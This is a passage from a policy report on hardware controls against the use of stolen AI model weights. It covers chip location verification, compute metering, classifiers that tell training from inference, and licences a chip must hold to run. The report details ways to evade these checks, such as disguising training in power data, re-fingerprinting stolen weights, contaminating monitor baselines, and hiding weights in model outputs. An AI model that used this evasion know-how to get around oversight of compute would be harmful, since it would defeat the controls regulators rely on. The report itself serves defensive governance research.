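Nvidia has said less about how the service determines location. Before its release, an Nvidia official told reporters that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the system uses delays. Nvidia's technical introduction to the finished product covers monitoring and attestation but does not mention timing. It is therefore unclear whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If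 it does not, an owner could keep the server in one country and the GPU in another.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, so its plan combines software with inspections, much as CSET recommends.

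Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a substantial deployment for a system that became generally available only in May 2026, but it is less than a quarter of the number of chips in Tavenner's smuggling estimate. The covered chips also may not belong to the customers most likely to smuggle, since most participants presumably joined when the service was voluntary.

The new requirement's effectiveness will depend on several details. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how auditors will verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. TechSpot points out that Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU, so an operator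 who removes the agent still has a working chip, although Nvidia could refuse to sell that operator more GPUs.

### A stolen model on a tracked chip

Suppose a state runs one stolen copy of the example model on 16 H100s that a front company has bought or rented in Malaysia. The chips stay where they are licensed to be, so they pass every location check.

Better timing would not change this result. Supporters of the method consider its narrow scope a strength. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reassures customers that the checks would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". This privacy protects honest customers' work, but it would also hide a stolen model running on the chip. The second design document acknowledges that the scheme does not cover adversaries who use cloud chips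 in permitted countries, or chips that a country makes for itself.

A state that would rather have the chips on its own territory can divert them there and stop responding to location checks. The chips keep working because inference requires no contact with a landmark. The landmarks record the missed checks, but these do not prove smuggling, since a chip may be broken or switched off, or a firewall may be blocking the messages. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location verification, suggests on-site audits for them. To make missed checks easier to interpret, the second design document would require owners to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service.

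Even a clear warning may come too late for the exporter to recover the chips. Avellar points out that timed replies give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A shell company can use that period to send the chips on to China and then disappear. The exporter would then learn of the problem from the first missed check, after the chips had reached China.

An alert that chips have been diverted can still prevent the next shipment. IAPS suggests using location data to find the suppliers and shipping companies behind a diversion, and a registry of every chip's buyer and expected location would make them easier to trace. Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and proposes that exporters and accredited auditors do part of the checking.

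Location checks help more when a smuggler needs more chips. Suppose a state uses front companies to buy the roughly 27,000 chips needed to run a million agents, and each front orders 1,000 chips a month. Without location checks, a single front could supply them all in 27 months. If missed location checks led Nvidia to cut off each front after two shipments, the state would need 14 fronts, and each new one would have to pass the seller's customer screening. Each extra front would also give investigators another chance to find the people behind the scheme.

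Location verification could therefore make large uncovered clusters slower and more expensive to assemble, even if a state is willing to lose some of its front companies. It does much less to prevent smaller uses, since the first shipment of 1,000 chips could already run dozens of copies of the model. Grunewald told Transformer that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 GPUs, enough to start a national service before anyone noticed that the chips had stopped responding.

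## Usage metering and telling inference from training

Location checks don't show what a chip is running. For that, a regulator would need a record of how much the chip computed, whether it was training a model or running one, and which model it ran. Counters can help measure the amount of computation, and researchers have become fairly good at detecting training. But a meter can't identify the model, which is the only part of the record that bears directly on theft.

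### What a chip can count

According to Ansari, an H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other chips and to the server's main processor. Hours of use are the easiest to record but don't show how much computation the chip did. A count of operations does, although the rules would have to specify whether an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. Memory traffic is a clue to the kind of work, because a chip generating text spends most of its time reading weights. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are working on one job.

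These counters are not secure enough for an outside regulator. O'Gara and colleagues outline a meter with signed readings, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, list the protections that such readings would need. Put together, a reading would resemble the attestation exchange described earlier:

1. A monotonic counter in secure memory adds up the chip's operations.
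2. The verifier asks for a reading and sends a nonce.
3. Protected code reads the counter directly and signs the total together with the nonce and a measurement of its own software.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the software, and compares the total with the previous one. At the inference rate used earlier, an H100 would add about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 30 days. A total that has fallen, or has risen faster than the chip can compute, shows that something is wrong.
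5. The verifier adds up the readings from all the owner's registered chips and investigates any that are missing.

The last step matters because an owner could report some chips accurately and leave out the rest.

Ansari compares three designs for the counter. The cheapest adapts the chip's existing counters, but it offers the least protection against the owner. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The third spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each counting down a permitted amount of use. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would be exposed across the chip's whole surface. Ansari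 suggests adapted counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and the enclosed processor for international agreements.

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. According to Ansari, CNAS expected it to take another four years before enough chips had the hardware. Metering is one of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The ratings run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (engineering work but no new science) and "requires R&D" to "speculative". These are the ratings most relevant to metering:

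| Mechanism | What it could provide | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | chip-hours per customer | currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | a rough measure of activity | currently deployable |
| Workload classification | training or inference | deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| On-chip metering | operations per chip | requires R&D |
| Attestation of a workload | facts about the program or model | requires R&D |
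| Limits on links between chips | a barrier to large training runs | near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative inside it |

Ansari points out that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

### How much computation

If the meters work, the obvious rule would copy the training thresholds and require a report once an owner's inference reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. The example model uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a billion tokens a day would use about 10²⁰ FLOP a day.

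| Use of the example model | Newly computed tokens per day | FLOP per day | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small operation | 1 billion | 10²⁰ | about 2,700 years |
| A service with DeepSeek's traffic of February 2025 | 434 billion | 4.3 × 10²² | about 6 years |
| A larger service | 1 trillion | 10²³ | 1,000 days |
| One million agents | about 4.8 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 7 months |

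A thief running one copy for espionage would never reach the threshold. A lower threshold would not fix this. At 10²² FLOP, the thief would have to report after 100 days, but an honest service with DeepSeek's traffic would have to report in under six hours.

However, a running total can't be interpreted the same way for training and inference. A training run ends, and its total gives some indication of how capable the finished model is likely to be. An inference total keeps growing for as long as the service runs, even though the model stays the same.

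A limit on the rate of computation makes more sense, because it reflects how many copies or agents an owner can run at once. Executive Order 14110 set a partial precedent by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that rate takes about 100,000 H100s at their nominal peak, so the 27,000 chips needed for a million agents would fall well below it. Owners could also avoid reporting by using slower links, since separate copies of a model need only ordinary internet connections.

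A rule for inference would therefore need a much lower limit and would have to count all of an owner's chips, wherever they are. A limit of 1,000 H100s or the equivalent would cover the national service and the workforce of agents but not a single copy. It would also cover many ordinary companies, so reporting would have to be cheap and routine for them. Chip-hours might be a good enough measure for this purpose. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This needs no new hardware, but it misses chips that a state owns, and a customer can split its work among several cloud companies or front companies.

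Electricity use is another possible measure, and an external meter can record it without relying on the chip's own counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. The main difficulty is that some operations use much more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. An operator can therefore use low-energy operations for its declared work and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

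In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do if it ran the declared kind of work all the time. The figure can exceed 1 because the declared 16-bit work takes up only 42 per cent of the time, and the hidden work fills the other 58 per cent in an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. This upper limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the upper limit to 0.059 with extra checks, such as re-running the declared work. Across 27,000 chips, that could still hide the work of 1,600 chips, or about 100 copies of the example model.

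### Training or inference

Training runs the same kind of forward pass as inference, then adds a backward pass and a weight update. When many chips train one model, they stop to combine their results, so the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests of different lengths constantly start and finish.

Classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort new cases, can detect these differences. Ansari cited one that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such methods on operators who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test two months later. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They disguised the training in 421 of the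 runs, for example by slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference.

The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. In a fleet of 10,000 chips running only inference, that would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm but would then miss more training. The hardest disguises to detect were those that exploited how the classifier worked. One placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measuring periods, so that training made up less than half of each. The classifier detected 43 to 87 per cent of such cases when its training data did not include the particular disguise.

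These results assume that the chip's readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could make up readings or replay old ones from permitted work. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The probe requires access to the building, and they expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

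The most effective disguise Gargiulo and Kulp tested was spreading low-rank adaptation (LoRA) updates thinly through ordinary inference. It is also the one a thief is most likely to want, because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights and can therefore remove a stolen model's refusals with little compute. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected 48 to 88 per cent of cases. Adding a rule that checked for the short dip in power during each weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

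It may also be possible to detect training from a data centre's main power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a program that follows the rhythm of training detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. To disguise a run, an operator had to vary the amount of work in each training step so much that small models needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to learn as well, and a day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and the method has not yet been tested in a real data centre.

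Large training runs look hard to hide from someone with trustworthy readings. Detecting training doesn't help much against a thief who only runs a stolen model, because even a perfect classifier would label that work as inference.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between inference and training less clear, because the model learns from attempts generated through ordinary inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the system has to keep generating new attempts because every update changes the model.

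Generating these attempts often takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91 per cent for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model when the limit on answers was 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 per cent when it was 32,000 or higher. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81 per cent of each step in the main reinforcement-learning stage for one model and 87 per cent for another.

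A meter that counts operations could classify the same project differently from one that counts hours. Learning from a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. If the system learns once from every token, training accounts for three-quarters of the operations, even though generation takes most of the time. Generation is slow partly because chips wait for data from memory, and partly because they sit idle until the longest answer is finished.

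The classifiers would have trouble too. Every training sample that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded contained a complete weight update within its five seconds. A typical step for the smaller CantoneseLLM model lasted 462 seconds, of which 373 were generation, so most five-second samples would contain no training. According to *ReFlow* (2026), some newer systems run generation and weight updates at the same time on separate machines. A chip that only generates would then look much like one serving a chatbot, except that it regularly receives new weights. For the example model, each update is 1 TB per copy unless the system compresses it. A regulator could look for this traffic, but would have to monitor the network as well as the chips.

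A state could use this method to improve a stolen model, and most of its chips would appear to be doing inference. Anyone writing a rule that exempts inference would have to decide whether the exemption covers these chips.

### Limits on links between chips

A regulator could use the limits on fast connections mentioned earlier to make training impractical, instead of trying to recognise it. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of these limits. A "fixed set" is a permanent group of chips with fast links only to one another. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and only a regulator can raise the number it may connect to. Chips could enforce either limit by encrypting everything they send and giving the key only to permitted partners.

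Ansari mentions a proposal to limit communication outside each group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, a group would take about 17 minutes to send a full set of adjustments for the example model, far longer than a normal training step. The text going in and out of a 16-chip inference site needs about a four-thousandth of that speed. The limit deliberately leaves room for this traffic, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for tokens to pass quickly between groups.

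The limits may not remain effective even against training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with similar results. That reduction would shorten the 17 minutes to 10 seconds. O'Gara and colleagues add that an owner might not need to tamper with every chip, because a few compromised ones could carry the combined adjustments between groups. Ansari found no quantitative study of which speed limit would stop frontier training while still allowing other large scientific computations.

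### Which model ran

A meter reading of 10²⁰ operations is the same whether the weights are stolen, licensed or free to download. Memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size, and researchers have used other physical signals to recover more of a network's design. But a state could claim to have trained its own model with the same design, and the meter's readings would not disprove this.

To identify the model, a verifier must link the computation to a particular set of weights. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using confidential computing to prove facts about a workload without revealing the weights or data. For inference, a protected part of the chip could compute a short fingerprint of the weights as it loads them, run the model, and sign a statement linking the fingerprint to the output. An AI company could use this to show that it is running the same model that passed a safety test. Making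 the method work across many chips is still a research problem. In a later taxonomy of controls on inference, Ansari treats such hardware-backed certificates as built on top of chip-level mechanisms, so they too could not be used until the hardware is available.

A verifier with a copy of the declared model can instead rerun some of the computation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose this as a defence for AI companies. An attacker who controls one of a company's servers could smuggle out the weights by hiding small pieces of them in ordinary answers. The company can catch this by checking whether the model would have produced those answers. Inference results can legitimately vary slightly between runs, so Rinberg and colleagues estimate how much variation is normal instead of requiring an exact match. They tested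 the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. It could help prevent theft of the weights, but it provides no way to inspect a thief's computers.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing its private contents. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite research in which a "hollow" model could pass such a proof of inference using little compute.

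All these methods need the operator to cooperate by supplying the weights, the inputs and outputs, or the proof itself. Someone who has stolen a model can refuse or, if pressed to comply, could prove that a harmless model ran on some of the chips and run the stolen one on the others. Even a sound proof shows only that the declared model ran and doesn't rule out other computation.

To rule out undeclared work, a verifier must account for everything the chips computed. The verifier would subtract what the declared models needed from the metered total and ask about the rest. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related approach that does not require a count. He recorded the current drawn by an H200 while a small language model read prompts, generated text or sat idle, then looked for departures from those patterns. The system flagged at least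 99.9 per cent of the samples that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work.

This is more promising for stolen models than a training detector, because an alarm means the work is undeclared, whatever it is. The patterns were quite specific. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the system flagged all prompt reading. But he used only one model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test whether the system could tell one model's inference from another's. Two models that differ only in their weights may have very similar patterns.

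The operator could also contaminate the recordings. When training made up 5 per cent of the samples used to set the alarm threshold, the system missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. A state could run the stolen model while inspectors made their recordings, so that the model's activity was recorded as normal.

A state could also declare a stolen model as its own. A verifier might then compare the fingerprint of the declared weights with one supplied by the company that lost them. This would catch only an exact copy, because a cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when a single weight changes. A thief may well change the weights anyway, by compressing them from eight bits to four so that the model runs on fewer chips, or by fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. A looser comparison of the weights or of the model's answers might still reveal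 the resemblance, but the verifier would need access to the suspect model, and a state that had stolen it would have little reason to allow that.

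## Licences that a chip must hold in order to run

A chip with an offline licence stops by default, and its owner needs a new signed permission to keep it running. By contrast, a chip that misses a location check or produces a suspicious meter reading keeps running until someone takes it away. The licence works without anyone having to find the chip or send it a command. This matters for diverted chips because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

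### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that might run on chips already sold. The licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100.

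Once the chip has checked its firmware and started up, licensing works as follows.

1. The chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own ID, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.
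3. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation.
4. If there is one, the chip records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

None of this requires an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip IDs to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

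RAND proposed a milder version in which an expired licence slows the chip to 1 per cent of its performance. Ansari reports that RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features. Slowing the chip does less harm to an owner who forgets to renew, but a thief could still make some use of it. Sixteen chips that normally process a billion tokens a day with a stolen model could still process about 10 million, which is plenty for studying the model.

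The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory, all described earlier. The first two stop an owner from loading firmware that lacks the licence check, and the memory stores the chip's ID and the record of used licences. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has the first two. Petrie infers that it also has the third, because rollback protection depends on it.

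It is unclear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. Each bit is a tiny fuse that the chip can blow only once. If every licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100 free, it can accept a new licence about every 18 days over a five-year life. With 20 fuses, each licence would have to last about three months. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random request each time it starts, which the regulator signs. This needs no permanent record, but the owner must contact the regulator after every restart.

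Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. A more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. The estimates were rough because chip designs are not public, and Petrie assumed that the manufacturer would want to do the work, since only the manufacturer can sign new firmware. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D".

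Getting owners to install the update is another problem. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. A smuggler would probably ignore all of these, so chips diverted before the update would stay outside the licensing scheme.

Petrie also concedes several ways around the licence. The existing hardware would not withstand a determined physical attack, although repeating one on thousands of chips could be hard. If a single firmware release had a security flaw, owners could still install it on any chip last updated before that release, even after the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could write unlimited licences. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring an attestation that the chip has used its old ones before it gets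 more.

### A stolen model under a time limit

The meter counts cycles whatever the chip is running, so an hour of inference uses up as much of the licence as an hour of training. Petrie chose cycles because they track hours of use and he only aimed to switch chips on or off. He thinks the firmware would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to recognise mining. Petrie wanted to prevent unregulated training, but the same licence would also stop a stolen model from running, without anyone having to identify the model.

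Some proposals use other units. O'Gara and colleagues mention operations or memory transfers, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses a budget in FLOP. A FLOP budget lasts longer when a chip is used for inference because, at the rates used earlier, a chip serving a model does about half as many operations per second as one in training. A budget that covered 90 days of training would therefore cover about 180 days of inference.

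Suppose a front company in Malaysia has 16 H100s with 90-day licences. On day 10, it hands them over to a state that has stolen the example model. Even if the regulator finds out that day and refuses to renew the licences, the chips can run for another 80 days. At a billion tokens a day, they would process 80 billion tokens in that time.

The state might lose some of that time by moving the chips. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. Because this inconveniences lawful owners, he recommends that chips store several licences to avoid interruptions. If each diverted chip held one spare 90-day licence, the state could unplug it, ship it and still run it for the full 90 days. Time in transit would not count, because an unpowered chip runs no clock cycles.

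Licences would be a greater obstacle to larger uses. In the earlier example, a front company diverts 1,000 chips a month. If each batch arrives with a fresh 90-day licence that nobody renews, the state will never have more than about 3,000 working chips. That is enough for a service with DeepSeek's traffic, but a million agents need 27,000. To keep that many running, the state would have to divert 9,000 chips a month, or 27,000 a month if licences lasted 30 days. Location checks alone can slow the growth of such a cluster but can't make its chips expire.

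This works only if the regulator knows which licences to refuse. The front company could keep requesting licences from Malaysia and forward them to Shenzhen. The regulator would therefore need separate evidence before each renewal, such as a recent location check. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. But if the state runs the stolen model on the chips while they are still in Malaysia, the chips will pass the location check and get their renewals.

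### How long a licence should last

A diverted chip stops running sooner if its licence is shorter, but lawful users also have less time to cope if the licensing service fails. The table assumes that renewal dates are spread evenly across chips and that the service is down for five days. A reserve is the time left on a chip's licence when the chip renews it.

| Renewal | Reserve | Longest run after diversion | Renewals per chip per year | Lawful chips stopped by the outage |
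|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | none | 90 days | 4 | 6% |
| Every 30 days | none | 30 days | 12 | 17% |
| Every 7 days | none | 7 days | 52 | 71% |
| Every day | none | 1 day | 365 | all |
| Every day | 5 days | 6 days | 365 | none |

Frequent renewal with a reserve is clearly better than a long licence if owners can automate it. But a reserve that keeps lawful users' chips running through a five-day outage also lets a diverted chip run for at least five days. A government that wanted its hospitals and companies to be able to run their chips for a month without the licensing service would have to accept that diverted chips could run for a month too.

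Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single firmware check with the thousands of small security blocks described earlier. He suggests licences lasting days, so that if the network fails, operators have time to get them by satellite or on storage devices. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, and it accepts only a licence issued in response to a random number it has just generated. A diverted chip would therefore need a new licence as soon as someone plugged it in, and its owner couldn't use one stored before the move.

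The drawback is that data must leave the chip. Petrie estimates the random numbers at about 10 kilobytes per request, and acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry that secrets could leak out with them. The 2024 firmware licences, when stored in advance, only have to travel inwards. For these licences, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

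### Licensing the workload

A workload licence would allow a chip to run only approved programs or models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a verifier examines and signs each job in advance, and the chip runs only jobs with a valid signature. The paper estimated that this was two to five years away and warned that the verifier might need extensive access to a developer's algorithms to judge whether a job followed the rules.

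Signing programs is the easier part. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires it in the areas where an AI company keeps its weights. Accelerators there must check the signature on all code, including the small routines that carry out individual steps of a computation. The firmware might also check that these routines run in an approved order. These checks are meant to prevent a hacked server from using the chips to leak confidential information.

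The same check would do little to stop people from running leaked weights. A program that runs language models will normally accept any weights in the right format, so once an authority had signed such a program, a thief could use it to run a stolen model.

To control which model it runs, the chip would also have to identify the weights. Petrie's 2025 paper mentions licences for specific weights, but only as future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a related system in which the operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights will be. Software then checks the declared model. A thief could declare a harmless model and load the stolen weights as input data, since both are numbers in memory. The authority would therefore have to approve the program and the weights together, and make sure the program could not use its input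 as a second model.

Even then, an operator could combine approved chips with others that lack the control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that chips check one another's certificates before working together. This could keep chips without the control out of a cluster of approved chips, but the operator could still use them separately.

### Permitted and forbidden models

An authority could block chips from running the models on a forbidden list, or let them run only the models on a permitted list. The table covers the case in which the chip recognises a model by a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights.

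| Model | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a stolen model | blocked once the victim supplies the fingerprint | blocked, unless the original is on the list for all chips |
| Altered copy of a stolen model | runs | blocked |
| A user's own model | runs | blocked until approved |
| Published open-weight model | runs | only approved versions run |

The forbidden list places little burden on lawful users but is very weak against theft. It depends on the victim discovering the theft, and any small change to the weights defeats it. For example, a thief can reorder the units in one layer of the network and rearrange their connections to match, which gives the file a new fingerprint without changing the function the model computes.

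A list of permitted models would block that altered copy. It might not block an exact copy, because the company that trained the model would presumably have got it approved for its own use. Each permission would therefore have to specify the chips or the owner as well as the model.

The burden on everyone else would be heavy. A single open-weight model may come in eight-bit, four-bit and more heavily compressed versions, and each would need separate approval, as would every version that a company fine-tuned on its own documents. Training would be even harder to license, because the weights change at every step and nobody can approve them all in advance. Developers would need a general permission to train, and a thief who obtained one could load stolen weights and present them as the starting point of a new training run.

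The authority would also need a test for approving models. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, suggests that chips could be restricted to deploying models that score above a threshold on an evaluation, such as one for safety. A stolen model might well pass, because its developer had probably trained it to be safe. The authority would therefore also have to ask where the model came from, and a state could lie about its origin.

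A permitted list might work for a limited group of chips, such as those exported to countries where diversion is common, but it's hard to imagine one for all AI computing. Some existing proposals would not restrict inference anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two examples, a ban on training across more than 16 GPUs and a rule that chips may train only approved models.

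### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Any list or rule would need frequent changes, while a chip may stay in use for many years. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for hardware that can enforce rules written after it was made. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure that contains the accelerator, its memory and a secure processor, the "guarantee processor" discussed earlier as a possible meter. This processor can monitor, block or encrypt what enters and leaves the accelerator.

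The rules are part of the secure processor's firmware. They could require a licence for computations of a certain size, limit the FLOP in a training run, or make a safety evaluation part of the run. A firmware update takes effect only if enough of the authorised parties sign it, for example five out of seven governments. The processor could require an update every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrived. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version the chip may use, so that an owner could not renew the licence while ignoring new rules.

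The enclosure protects the processor from the owner. Sensors, such as a conductive mesh in the walls, detect attempts to open it. The system then erases its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* also proposes an independent power source, because otherwise the owner could turn off the sensors by unplugging the machine. Whether such an enclosure would withstand an attack by a state is a separate question.

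To enforce workload rules, the secure processor must monitor what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne favour a log in which the operator declares each operation and the processor recalculates a random sample to check. They estimate that the log would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators on one job, the total would be a gigabyte per second, too much for each device to store. Sixteen chips running the example model would produce only 160 kilobytes per second, so small inference sites should be much easier to log than large training runs. The log would not show that the weights were stolen. FlexHEG could enforce a permitted list more securely than ordinary firmware, but the authority would still have to decide what to put on the list.

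Progress on prototypes has been slow. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The goal in the memo from the same month was to have "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. By April 2025, there was a prototype that took detailed power measurements, and Petrie and Aarne set out a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to build a version for leading accelerators. A year later, Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that lack a working prototype.

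Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They thought it would take two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware, and longer if chip designers had to build them in. Meeting the 2027 target now looks very unlikely.

### Objections to a licensing authority

Petrie's 2024 paper argues against letting chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Instead, the regulator would decide, and the manufacturer would only distribute the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a central authority that would consider current risks, the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules.

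Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept someone abroad being able to switch off their chips. The usual reply is to require several governments to sign each licence. If k of n governments must sign, then n − k + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing. Under a five-of-seven rule, a signatory that stole a model would need four other governments to license its own chips, but only two allies to block everyone else's licences. Requiring all seven signatures would let any one government stop the whole system. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, including what happens when a government fails to respond.

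Owners may also fear that the authority will spy on them or keep adding restrictions. Petrie and colleagues propose making flexHEG fully open source and letting no message leave the device until the owner has reviewed it. They also suggest letting owners switch permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. That would protect owners from an overbearing regulator, but it could let a thief keep running a stolen model indefinitely. Any limit of 16 chips or more would allow a copy of the example model to run. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could repair a security flaw in the minimal rules without the owner's cooperation. They suggest slowing chips that use this option, but admit that the right level is hard to choose.

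In a later primer, CNAS (2024) argues that hardware controls can be good or bad depending on their design. Its example of a good control is again from the iPhone, whose Secure Enclave helps deter theft. The comparison is technically fair, but making a phone unusable to thieves benefits its owner, whereas a chip licence also restricts the owner.

A licensing failure during a crisis could be very damaging. Petrie (2025) acknowledges that chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup is another target for theft, so he would also require several parties to use their keys together and would give different batches of chips different keys. If an enemy disabled the licensing service during a war, covered chips would stop as their licences ran out, while the enemy's uncovered chips kept working.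 Requiring licences only for chips exported to countries with a high risk of diversion, a use that O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would limit the damage at home but would not help customers in those countries.

Those customers might prefer to buy chips that a foreign government can't switch off. But Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that licensing could open up sales that export controls would otherwise prohibit. CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", in which the US government promises chip companies better access to foreign markets if they build in specified security features. The government might, for instance, agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or relax its policy of normally refusing exports to lower-risk customers in China. The politics are unsettled, since the US chip-security bills bar kill switches while Representative Bill Foster has planned a bill on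 licensing.

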